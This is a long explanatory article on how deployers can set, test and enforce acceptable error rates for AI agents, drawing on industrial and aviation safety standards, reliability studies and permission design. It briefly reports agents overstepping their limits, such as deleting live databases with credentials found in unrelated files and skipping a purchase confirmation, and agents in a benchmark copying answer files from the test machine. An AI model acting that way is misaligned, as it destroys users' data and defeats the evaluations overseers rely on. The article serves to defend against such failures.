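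The lowest figures in each column match the limits in the standard itself, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Some summaries get the figures wrong. Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ Frequently Asked Questions* prints the low-demand figures under the heading "per hour", which would let a SIL 4 system fail every 1 to 11 years. Rabanser and colleagues write that SIL 4 requires a probability of dangerous failure below 10⁻⁵, but that is the bottom of the low-demand band, and any probability below 10⁻⁴ meets the SIL 4 limit.

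These levels apply to the protection, and the equipment may go wrong far more often. For an agent, the nearest equivalent of that protection is the approval gate that blocks its wrongful actions. If an agent attempts a wrongful deletion once in 1,000 runs and the gate misses one attempt in 100, one run in 100,000 ends in a wrongful deletion, assuming the two failures are independent.

At 1,000 runs a day, the agent makes about one attempt a day, so the hourly figures apply. A gate that misses one attempt in 100 would fail about every 100 days, or roughly 4 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour. That is 40 times the limit for SIL 1, the lowest level, although the miss rate per attempt might seem to qualify.

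A second gate may help less than a deployer expects. Formulas in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) include a share of failures that affect several protective channels at once. If two gates each miss 1 attempt in 100 and their failures are independent, both miss the same attempt about once in 10,000. If a tenth of each gate's failures have a cause that also defeats the other, both miss about one attempt in 900. Two gates built on the same language model could easily share more than a tenth of their failures.

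### Aviation's target of one in a billion

Aviation sets its best-known target per hour of flight. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training provider, gives the European limit for a catastrophic failure condition as an average probability of 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. A failure condition is a particular way the aircraft's systems can fail, such as losing all flight controls. The limits are looser for less severe failures.

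The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how to derive the acceptable rate for a single failure condition from a limit for the whole aircraft. The safety objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. If a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one is allowed a hundredth of that total, or one per billion flight hours. The popular target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is therefore 100 times too strict when applied to the whole aircraft.

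The target also takes account of how many aircraft are flying. Sassofia describes an "extremely improbable" failure as one that engineers do not expect even once in the operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. The maker of an agent could similarly set a target for all the copies its customers run.

Aircraft designers use probabilities, but they also have to assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the FAA, the American aviation regulator, told them to design aircraft so that a single failure would not prevent continued safe flight and landing.

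### What transfers to agents

For agents, the most useful of these ideas is probably to assume that any single component can fail. A deployer can assume that the agent will at some point issue the most harmful command its credentials permit, and check that the company would survive. This works even if nobody knows the agent's error rate, as is usual.

It also makes sense to demand lower rates for more severe errors and to divide a total allowance among the different ways of failing. But the numbers do not transfer. Aviation's target concerns deaths, and a company that deletes expired records has no reason to spend as much on preventing a $500 error. The IEC leaves it to each industry's committees to assign levels to particular safety functions, though it accepts that a user could apply the standard to equipment whose failure would cause serious economic loss.

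Reliability is also harder to measure for agents than for aircraft. Hours of flight are fairly comparable, but one run of an agent may take 5 tool calls and another 500, so an error rate per run means little unless the deployer says what kind of run it covers.

Engineers can list most of the ways a flight control system can fail, but nobody could do this for an agent that writes its own commands. Before the PocketOS incident, few people would have listed the possibility that an agent would find a token in an unrelated file and use it to delete the storage volume. Agents also change more often than certified aircraft, since a new model, tool or instruction can alter their behaviour overnight and make earlier evidence out of date.

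Much of the arithmetic in IEC 61508 concerns hardware that wears out at random. The standard acknowledges that nobody can in general quantify the probability of "systematic" failures, which come from mistakes in design. A manufacturer can still claim a target if it has met all the standard's requirements for avoiding and controlling such failures. An agent's errors look more like design mistakes than like worn parts, because they come from what the model learned and the instructions it received. No comparable requirements for language models yet have decades of industrial experience behind them, so a claim that an agent meets SIL 3 would have little meaning.

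A safety integrity level (SIL) could make sense for a simple check outside the agent, such as a program that refuses every command to delete a database. Engineers can list such a program's inputs and test them, and its behaviour does not depend on how the agent justifies a command.

### "As good as a careful employee"

Many deployers will prefer the more familiar standard that an agent is reliable enough if it makes mistakes no more often than a careful employee would. This standard is useful because it compares the agent with the real alternative, an employee who also makes mistakes.

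Engineers have estimated human error rates for decades, mostly for nuclear plants and other heavy industry. One widely used method, Jeremy Williams's Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique from the 1980s, starts from typical rates for different kinds of task:

| Task | Typical error rate |
|---|---|
| Familiar, well-designed and highly practised routine task | 1 in 2,500 |
| Returning a system to an earlier state by following a procedure, with some checking | 1 in 330 |
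| Routine, practised task done quickly with little skill | 1 in 50 |
| Complex task that needs much understanding and skill | 1 in 6 |

The method then multiplies these rates by up to 11 if people are short of time and by up to 8 if they have no obvious way to reverse a mistake. All the figures give only a rough idea of how often people make mistakes, because they have wide ranges and an office differs from a control room.

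If deleting expired records is like following a procedure with some checking, an employee would make an error about once in 330 deletions. That rate is acceptable when an error costs $500, but about 30 times too high when an error costs $50,000. Companies still let employees do such work because they rarely rely on one person's accuracy. They add second signatures, spending limits and restricted accounts, and employees also catch many of their own mistakes before any harm is done. A fair comparison between an agent and an employee should therefore include the safeguards around each.

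Even then, an agent with the same error rate as an employee can do more harm if it acts more often. An employee who deletes 50 records a day for 220 days makes 11,000 deletions a year and, at 1 error in 330, about 33 errors. An agent ten times as accurate that makes a million deletions a year would make about 300 errors. If the company previously left most of those records alone, the agent has added about 270 errors, although each of its deletions is less likely to be an error than the employee's.

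The faster an error happens, the harder it is to stop partway. A person deleting the wrong records one by one may become suspicious by the third. The script at Atlassian deleted about 38 customer sites a minute, and the deletion by PocketOS's agent took a single command.

Copies of an agent tend to share their mistakes. If one of 100 employees misunderstands the rule for expired records, the other 99 still apply it correctly and may notice the difference. If 100 copies of an agent have the same ambiguous instruction, they may all misread it. But a developer can correct all the copies at once, while a manager would have to retrain people one at a time. Agents also don't get tired at the end of a shift.

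A better version of the standard would compare total harm. Over a month, the agent should do no more damage than the employees whose work it takes over, and no single mistake should do more damage than an employee's mistake could before somebody noticed it. A company that has kept records of its employees' errors can use them for this comparison.

### What official rules ask for

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding a decision or stopping the system. The oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must include the system's accuracy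 levels and the metrics used to measure them.

Neither article gives a number. The Act comes closest in Article 9, which requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they define in advance. The thresholds must suit the system's purpose, so in practice the provider has to set an acceptable error rate and be able to defend it.

These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and lifts, they start on 2 August 2028. An agent that deletes a car rental company's expired bookings would probably not count as high-risk, however much it could damage the business.

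Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* deals with agents directly but is voluntary. It asks organisations to assess each use before deploying an agent, considering how much error the setting tolerates, what the agent can change and whether anyone can reverse its actions. They should then limit the agent's tools and permissions, decide which actions need human approval, and test and monitor the agent. The framework leaves the acceptable error rate to the organisation.

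In the United States, the standards institute NIST published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. Under the framework, organisations determine for themselves how much risk they will tolerate. In February 2026, NIST announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, with early work on security and on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission to act. That work is relevant to which systems an agent can reach, but it does not set an acceptable rate of accidental errors.

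The IEC is also revising its standard. The 2025 draft in iTeh Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* keeps the same lower limits on failure rates and divides AI software into three classes. It covers the first class, but the second only together with additional requirements from another document. For the third, it mentions only the hardware that runs the software. A general-purpose language model is unlikely to belong to the first class, so the new edition will probably not give deployers a ready-made level for their agents.

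Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* says voting on the new edition closes on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2010 edition remains current until then.

None of these rules and frameworks sets a numerical error rate for agents in general. This is reasonable, since the same rate can be far too strict in one setting and dangerously lenient in another. But a deployer who follows all of them still has to choose a rate and record the reasons for it.

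### From severity to a required rate

The table below shows how a deployer could make that choice, using a made-up benefit of $5 per run. Errors in each of the four classes may cost an average of up to $1 per run, which leaves a gain of at least $1. The highest acceptable error rate in each class is therefore $1 divided by the largest loss in that class. If a run brought in $50 instead, the rates could be ten times as high, but the caps on the worst loss would stay the same.

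The rates cover errors that take effect after all checks. They are upper limits, and users may demand lower rates. Few customers would tolerate even trivial mistakes in one of every 50 tasks, even if the calculated limit is that high. For severe errors, the acceptable rate is too low for almost any deployer to confirm by testing, so the checks and the recovery plan have to provide most of the protection.

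| Severity of one error | Largest loss | Highest rate | Checks | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a misfiled draft | $50 | 1 in 50 runs | An error budget and a random sample of finished runs | The user reverses it |
| Moderate, such as a few deleted records | $500 | 1 in 500 runs | An error budget, a larger sample and a log that the agent cannot change | Staff reverse it within a working day |
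| Serious, such as a day without service | $50,000 | 1 in 50,000 runs | An automated check outside the agent and an hourly limit on changes | Staff restore a tested backup within hours |
| Severe, but within what the company and its insurer can pay | $5 million | 1 in 5 million runs | A person approves each action that could cause it | Staff restore a separate copy that the agent cannot reach, and have practised doing so |
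| Intolerable: it would close the business or do outsiders harm that nobody can repair | Above the cap | No rate is low enough | The agent may prepare the action, but only a person can carry it out | The company keeps a separate copy and a plan for warning and compensating people |

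## How to test whether an agent meets that rate

A required error rate is useful only if the deployer can measure how often the agent makes errors. Published tests of agents usually report an average success rate, which leaves out much of what a deployer needs to know.

### What an average success score hides

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on a task that a company runs every weekday. If the runs are independent, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The agent will therefore fail at least once in about two weeks out of five.

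Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them succeed. For this agent, pass@5 is 99.999% and pass^5 is 59%. A programmer who can run an agent five times and keep the best result benefits from a high pass@5, but a company whose agent issues each refund only once needs a high pass^5.

An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Two agents could each succeed in 90% of their runs on the same 100 tasks. A steady agent always completes the same 90 tasks and fails the other 10, while an erratic agent has a 90% chance of completing each task. If each agent does every task five times, the steady agent gets 90 tasks right all five times and the erratic agent only about 59. The company can give the steady agent's 10 hard tasks to an employee, but it can't tell in advance which of the erratic agent's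 runs will fail.

Agents also tend to succeed less often on longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures this with "time horizons". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time. METR uses more than a hundred software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model around eight times on each task, then fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.

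In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 80% horizon was a little over three hours, according to a second-hand report, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. If both figures are right, a user who wants the model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% has to give it tasks about a fifth as long.

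Most deployers need a success rate far above 80%. On a curve of this kind, each fourfold increase in the odds of success shortens the task by a factor of about 5.3. Extending the curve would give tasks of about four minutes at 99% success and about 14 seconds at 99.9%. These are rough illustrations, because 16 hours is only a lower limit and the curve may have a different shape so far from the measured points.

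A time horizon also depends on the tasks in the test. When METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks in January, its estimates for 14 models changed somewhat, though generally within the earlier margins of error. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, repeat METR's caution that a horizon does not show that an organisation can delegate every shorter task. Agents did worse on less structured work. Like a success rate, a horizon does not measure how much damage an agent's errors cause.

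### How the Princeton study measured reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tried to measure what the average leaves out. Their study, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on two sets of tasks:

- GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, which may require searching the web, reading files or running code.
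- τ-bench (tau-bench) is the simulated customer-service desk mentioned in the first section, which belongs to an airline. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as wrong answer keys.

Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, sometimes with typing errors and abbreviations, and changed data formats, for example from "2025-01-15" to "Jan 15, 2025". In a further test, they injected timeouts, server errors and other faults into 20% of the agent's calls. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. They used these runs to score the agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

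**Consistency** means that the agent gets the same result each time, takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money. For results, the score on one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and one that succeeds in only three of them scores 0.04. An agent scores 1 if all five runs succeed, but also if all five fail. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completes only 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80 for consistent results, presumably because it fails so regularly.

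Using only five runs slightly inflates this score. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2, because chance alone sometimes produces four or five matching results. The formula in an earlier version of the study wrongly gave 0 to every task on which the five runs disagreed at all, until four readers reported the mistake. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, which comes from that earlier version. In the corrected tracker, the scores run from 0.55 to 0.87.

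**Robustness** is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy. If rewording the instructions lowers accuracy from 80% to 68%, the agent scores 68/80, or 0.85. Most models did well with injected faults and changed formats, but many did worse when the request was reworded. The fault test may have been too easy. In the study's pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, so only about 2% of calls would reach the agent as lasting failures.

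**Predictability** is how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that the agent gave higher confidence to a task it completed than to one it failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Good discrimination is necessary if people will check only the doubtful cases. An agent that states 80% confidence for every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which results to check.

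The overall predictability score combines calibration and discrimination, but it can be high even when discrimination is poor. One agent in the tracker has an accuracy of 80.0%, a discrimination score of 0.54 and a predictability score of 0.81. If it had stated 80% confidence after every task, its predictability score would have been 0.84.

**Safety** is the score for rule breaches introduced in the first section. The language model that judged the breaches was GPT-4o.

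### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. This score rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. In the tracker, the most accurate agent completes 80.0% of tasks and has a reliability score of 0.85, while the least accurate completes 16.7% and has a score of 0.69. The reliability scores are close partly because an agent can earn a high consistency score by always failing, so they don't mean that the two agents are almost equally useful.

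Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke rules much less often. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

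Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets of tasks cover little of what agents do and that another harness could give different results. Their choice of measures is also partly subjective. They set the models' randomness to zero where they could, which may make the agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

They claim that their measures could have revealed the weaknesses behind Replit's deletion and Operator's egg purchase before release. This is plausible, but they did not test either product. If Operator skipped its confirmation in one purchase out of 200, a test of 130 independent purchases would have missed the fault about half the time.

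The newest models on the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, released between February and May 2026. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Princeton had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8, and companies have released stronger models since, so the results don't show whether the trend has continued.

### Whether better models will make these tests unnecessary

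Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability because current agents are far from perfect. Below 100% accuracy, two agents with the same average can differ as much as the steady and erratic agents above. Some people argue that separate measurement is unnecessary because reliability will follow from capability. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of a model that never failed, since it would be consistent and could truthfully state full confidence every time. However, they expect researchers to keep writing harder tests, which better models will also fail some of the time.

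In their post on the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, at which point the pattern of failures no longer matters. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it, but acknowledge that they could be wrong, since agents would be fully reliable within three years if the trend in their early results continued in a straight line. They expect slower progress because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the last.

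Their reply is convincing for general assistants, which face new kinds of tasks all the time. On a narrow task, such as filing invoices that always have the same layout, an agent might well reach 99.9%, but the deployer would have to confirm this by testing. At 100,000 runs a day, the agent would still fail 100 times a day, and its accuracy would not show whether it had misfiled those invoices or deleted them.

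### Why severe violations need their own count

The Princeton safety score combines the frequency and severity of breaches in one number, so all three agents in this table score 0.99. Each row describes a test of 10,000 tasks.

| Tasks with a breach | Severity | Weight | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Low | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 200 | Medium | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 100 | High | 1 | 0.99 |

A score of 0.99 can mean that the agent did something as bad as deleting a customer's data 100 times. Even the errors in the medium row may be unacceptable. The judging model is told to rate exposure of personal data at 6 to 8 out of 10, and the formula counts ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium. An agent could therefore expose personal data in 200 of 10,000 tasks and still score 0.99.

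Before the test, a deployer should list the wrongful actions that would do the most harm, such as deleting customers' records or sending a medical file to a stranger, and count each one separately. It should calculate the rate of each action using only the runs in which the agent could have taken it. If an agent had no way to delete anything in 9,000 of 10,000 test runs, only the other 1,000 are evidence of how often it deletes the wrong thing.

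### The rule of three

An agent that commits no severe violation in a test may still commit them too often. The rule of three shows how long a clean test has to be. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without an error is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

Suppose the deployer wants an agent whose error rate is at the limit to have no more than a 5% chance of passing. Then pn must be at least ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

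n ≈ 3/p

The deployer needs about 30,000 error-free runs to rule out an error rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, and about 3 million to rule out a rate above 1 in a million. The table also includes the four rates from the previous section's severity table.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free runs needed | Time at 1,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 150 | Under 4 hours |
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | A day and a half |
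| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | A month |
| 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 8 years |
| 1 in 5 million | 15 million | 41 years |

A small company can test for minor and moderate errors in a few days. For the agent that deletes expired records, confirming the limit for a $5 million error would take eight years. Running many copies at once would shorten the test, but the 3 million runs would still cost $300,000 at an assumed 10 cents each.

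A single error makes the test much longer. If the agent makes one error in 30,000 runs, the deployer can rule out only error rates above about 1 in 6,300. A test that allows one error needs about 47,000 runs to rule out rates above 1 in 10,000. The deployer should fix the number of runs and allowed errors in advance, because a team that keeps extending a test until the agent passes will approve too many bad agents.

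An agent that meets the limit can still fail the test. If the limit is 1 error in 10,000 runs, an agent that errs at half that rate, once in 20,000, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without an error. To have a 90% chance, it would have to err about once in 300,000 runs.

By the same arithmetic, small tests can reveal little about rare harm. If an agent committed no severe violation on the 26 customer-service tasks in the Princeton study, its true violation rate could still be as high as 11%. This limit would fall to 2.3% if all 130 runs were independent, but they were repeated attempts at the same 26 tasks.

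### When error-free runs mislead

The rule of three applies only if the runs are independent. Suppose a deployer reaches 30,000 runs by giving an agent 300 tasks 100 times each. If the agent's errors depend mainly on the task, such as an unusual date format that it always misreads, the deployer has effectively tested only 300 cases. Finding no errors would then rule out a rate above 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000. Chatrath and colleagues therefore group repeated runs of a case instead of counting them as new cases. They also advise deployers to account for related cases, such as several requests from one customer.

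Time can link errors in the same way. An agent that runs 1,000 times a day could complete its 30,000 runs in April and still fail every run on the last day of the financial year. Tests should therefore cover different customers, dates and system states, even if this means fewer runs of each.

Reliability engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this requires a clear definition of failure and a description of what the system will face in use. Both are hard to provide for an agent that may meet any website, tool or instruction. For an agent used in one company, the deployer can reasonably start with a sample of past tasks and run them on a copy of the live system. The copy should have the same tools and permissions, but with harmless imitations of the services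 that send emails or move money.

Deliberately recreating dangerous situations can make a test much shorter. PocketOS's agent deleted the volume after it encountered a credential mismatch. Suppose such mismatches occur in one run out of 1,000 and the deployer wants them to cause fewer than one deletion in a million runs. To meet that target, the agent's deletion rate must be below one in 1,000 mismatches. Showing this takes about 3,000 runs that each include a mismatch and end without a deletion, instead of 3 million ordinary runs without one. This method works only for triggers that the deployer has thought of and whose frequency it roughly knows.

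Faults in the test environment can also make an agent look better or worse than it is. Researchers at Princeton found that agents could reach the answers to GAIA tasks in a file on the test computer, and that many had gone straight to copies of the answers on the web. File paths also revealed the name of the test to the agent. Agents also failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because the harness lacked the software to open it. The researchers corrected these problems before publishing the final results.

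A new model, tool or instruction can make earlier evidence out of date, so a deployer that changes any of them can't simply add the old runs to the new count. If a full test takes a month and the agent changes every two weeks, the agent will always change before the test is finished. The deployer can ask the supplier to keep a model version available, postpone its own changes, and start each new version on tasks where errors are easy to reverse.

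Chatrath and colleagues distinguish changes by what the deployer has to repeat:

- If only the target or the assumed cost of human review changes, the deployer can recalculate from the existing records.
- If the definition of success changes, it can score the old runs again, provided the records contain everything the new definition needs.
- If the agent, its tools or the kind of cases it receives change materially, it has to run the test again.

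### READY: testing an agent together with its reviewers

When an agent can't meet the required rate on its own, people can check part of its work. READY, the method that Scale AI's researchers published in September 2026, tests the agent and its reviewers as one system. In its simplest form, it has five steps:

1. The deployer defines what counts as a correct result and chooses a target, such as 76% of cases correct after any human review.
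2. It runs the agent on a representative set of cases with known answers. For each case it records whether the agent was right and how confident the agent said it was.
3. It uses some of the cases to find the cheapest review policy that meets the target. The policy here is a confidence threshold: the company accepts results at or above it and sends the rest to a person.
4. It freezes the policy, so that nobody can adjust the threshold to suit the final test.
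5. It applies the policy to the remaining cases, which nobody used to choose the threshold. The agent passes only if the lower end of the confidence range for reliability reaches the target.

The estimate in the last step combines the two groups of cases:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted results + share reviewed × accuracy after review

In the clinical-audit study, agents answered questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Chatrath and colleagues used 375 cases to choose each policy and another 375 to test it. At the 76% target, the two systems compared in the previous section had these results:

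| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone, first 375 cases | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share reviewed, unseen cases | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of accepted results | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower end of the range (95% confidence) | 79.7% | 82.6% |

The accuracy of accepted results can be calculated from the published figures. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues measured this property, called discrimination, and here it determines how much work is left for people.

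The difference in review is less precise than it looks. Both systems ended well above 76%, partly because Chatrath and colleagues aimed for 81% when they chose the thresholds. An agent that states only a few confidence levels also allows few thresholds, so its policy may send far more cases to a person than the target requires. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. Yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on only 33.9%, because the nearest threshold available for Qwen overshot the target by 11 points. Comparing systems at several targets is fairer.

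One policy that looked adequate failed when tested on unseen cases. It used GLM-5.2 and would have had a person review only 10.9% of cases. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, but the lower end of the range was 72.5%, which was too low to pass. Across all the targets that Chatrath and colleagues tried, only 46% of policies aimed exactly at the target passed, compared with 95% of those aimed five points higher.

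Without any review, three of the 16 systems reached 75.7% on the first group of cases, close to the 76% target. At a target of 85%, every system would have needed a person to review more than 90% of cases. The study counted every wrong answer equally and did not test READY's optional limit on severe losses. Even if an agent had made no mistakes in 375 unseen cases, its true error rate could still have been as high as 1 in 125, by the rule of three.

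The results also depend on Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that clinician review would produce the right answer 90% of the time, which is why no policy in the study could exceed 90% reliability. No clinician reviewed the cases that the policies sent for review. The study used the same figure for every case, although the cases on which an agent is least confident may well be the hardest for people too.

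They also calculated that reviewers would have to be 67.7% accurate for Sonnet 5 to pass and 80.5% accurate for GPT-5.4 to pass. A deployer can check whether its own staff are that accurate by mixing cases with known answers into their normal work. It should use difficult cases and the usual time limits, because reviewers who do well on a few easy cases may do much worse at the end of a long queue.

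## How to limit access and decide which actions need approval

A deployer can't show by testing alone that an agent's severe errors are rare enough, so it also has to make those errors harder to commit. It can take five measures, in this order:

1. Remove every tool and permission that the task does not need.
2. Separate the test system from production, so that no credential opens both.
3. Restrict each credential to one purpose.
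4. Cap the size of any single change.
5. Add approval gates, points at which an action waits until a person or an automated check allows it.

The first four measures work even when nobody is watching, and they add little overhead to each run once someone has set them up. An approval gate takes time at every action it covers and stops only some of the wrongful actions. So it makes sense to add gates last, after the other limits have reduced the number of actions to review.

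### The five measures in one example

Suppose the small company that sells appointment software to dental practices wants an agent to move patients' appointments when a dentist is ill. Full access to the database would let the agent do this, but would also let it delete every practice's records. The developers can instead write a small program with three functions: list a dentist's appointments, move one appointment, and send the patient a standard message. The agent can call these functions but cannot write its own database commands, so it might still move an appointment to the wrong day but cannot delete any records.

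The developers should then test the agent on a copy of the database with invented patients, using a separate credential that the live system rejects. Replit began to separate development and production databases after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live data in July 2025. With separate databases, the same command would have emptied only the development copy. Developers still need a separate check when they apply finished changes to the live database, because a change that removes a column of data will remove it there too.

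The agent's live credential should work only for the three functions. A credential with wider access is dangerous, as in the case of PocketOS, whose token for web domains could also delete storage.

Next, the developers cap the size of a change. The program can count the appointments a request would affect and refuse the request if there are too many. If a dentist rarely sees more than 30 patients a day, a cap of 30 per request and 60 per hour would leave room for ordinary work. The hourly cap is necessary because an agent can split one large change into many small ones. The developers can set both caps by checking past records for the size of legitimate changes. If a cap blocks normal work every week, somebody will soon raise it or switch it off.

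After limiting the agent's access, the developers decide which of the remaining actions need approval. For example, the agent might move appointments without asking, but wait for a receptionist's approval before it messages all of a day's patients.

These limits also make an agent less useful. This one could not move a patient to a different dentist until a developer added a function for it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about the company's programming agent, describes a similar problem with sandboxes, which isolate an agent from other systems. Sandboxes are safe, but developers have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. The effort is easier to justify for an agent that does the same job every day than for a programming assistant that needs different tools each day, so developers of such assistants tend to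 rely more on approval.

### Why a permission is stronger than an instruction

If the dental company gave its agent full access to the database and told it never to delete a patient, the instruction would only be part of the text from which the language model produces its next command. The model would probably follow it nearly every time, but nothing would stop a command that broke the rule. With a permission, the database checks the agent's credential after the model has produced the command and rejects any deletion the credential doesn't allow, whatever led the model to attempt it.

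Suppose a model follows an instruction not to delete data in 999 of every 1,000 situations where it matters. If 5,000 such situations arise in a year, the model will break the instruction about five times. Giving the model a credential without permission to delete would block those deletions, if the credential is set up correctly.

Claude Code offers both kinds of limit. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, if a user tells the agent "don't push", an automated check will block attempts to send code to a shared server. But the check finds this limit by rereading the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and removes the message. For a "hard guarantee", Anthropic tells users to add a deny rule, which blocks the named action in every mode.

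Instructions are still useful because they can express preferences that permissions can't, such as offering anxious patients a morning appointment. They also reduce the number of wrongful actions that the other limits have to stop. Permissions can also be set incorrectly, as Amazon said of the role its Kiro agent used. The agent must not be able to change any of its limits. Anthropic's automated check, for example, blocks changes to the agent's own permission settings by default.

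### How teams limit agents already in use

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied how companies keep their agents reliable enough to use. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results cover 86 agents in production or in a pilot with real users.

Reliability was the main obstacle to development. When asked for their top priority, 38% of respondents chose a category that combined reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users. Only 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. Teams seldom dealt with reliability by training a better model. They mostly restricted what the agent could do and where it could do it:

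- **Read-only use.** One team's agent investigates faults and writes bug reports for engineers, but cannot change the production system.
- **Sandboxes.** Some agents make their changes in an isolated copy, and the changes reach production only after passing automatic checks.
- **Internal users.** Employees were the main users of 52% of the agents. Several teams released their agents internally first because errors would do less harm there and experts were available to correct them.
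- **Restricted interfaces.** One team put a layer of software between the agent and the production system, much like the dental company's three functions.

Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it, so a junior employee can't use the agent to reach records that only a manager may see. The user's permissions should be the upper limit, since a user often has far more access than one task needs.

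Most teams also limited how much an agent could do alone. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had set the main sequence of steps in advance. For example, one agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in a sandbox with strict automated tests.

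The study is good evidence of what teams do, but weaker evidence that these limits work. The teams described their own systems, many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks, and the study focused on agents that had reached real users. To find out whether restricted agents cause less damage, researchers would also have to count the failures of unrestricted ones. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as lasting estimates, because agents are changing quickly.

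### Which actions merit approval

Deployers can place approval gates better by considering whether an action is reversible and how many people or records it could affect than by requiring approval after a fixed number of steps. With a gate at every tenth step, for example, an agent could delete a customer's account at the third step without approval, then have to wait for approval to run a harmless search at the tenth.

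| Can anyone reverse it? | One person or record | Many people or records |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, exactly and quickly | Renaming a file: no approval, but keep a log | Sorting 5,000 shared files: an automated check and a cap |
| Only by compensating for it | A £40 refund: no approval below a spending limit | Refunds to 2,000 customers: a person approves the batch |
| No | An email to a customer: an automated check, or a person if it contains private data | Deleting the only copy of customers' records: the agent prepares the deletion and a person carries it out |

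The deployer may need to adjust this for severity. A spelling mistake in a newsletter to 10,000 readers does little harm, but an email that gives one patient the wrong dose for a medicine could kill them.

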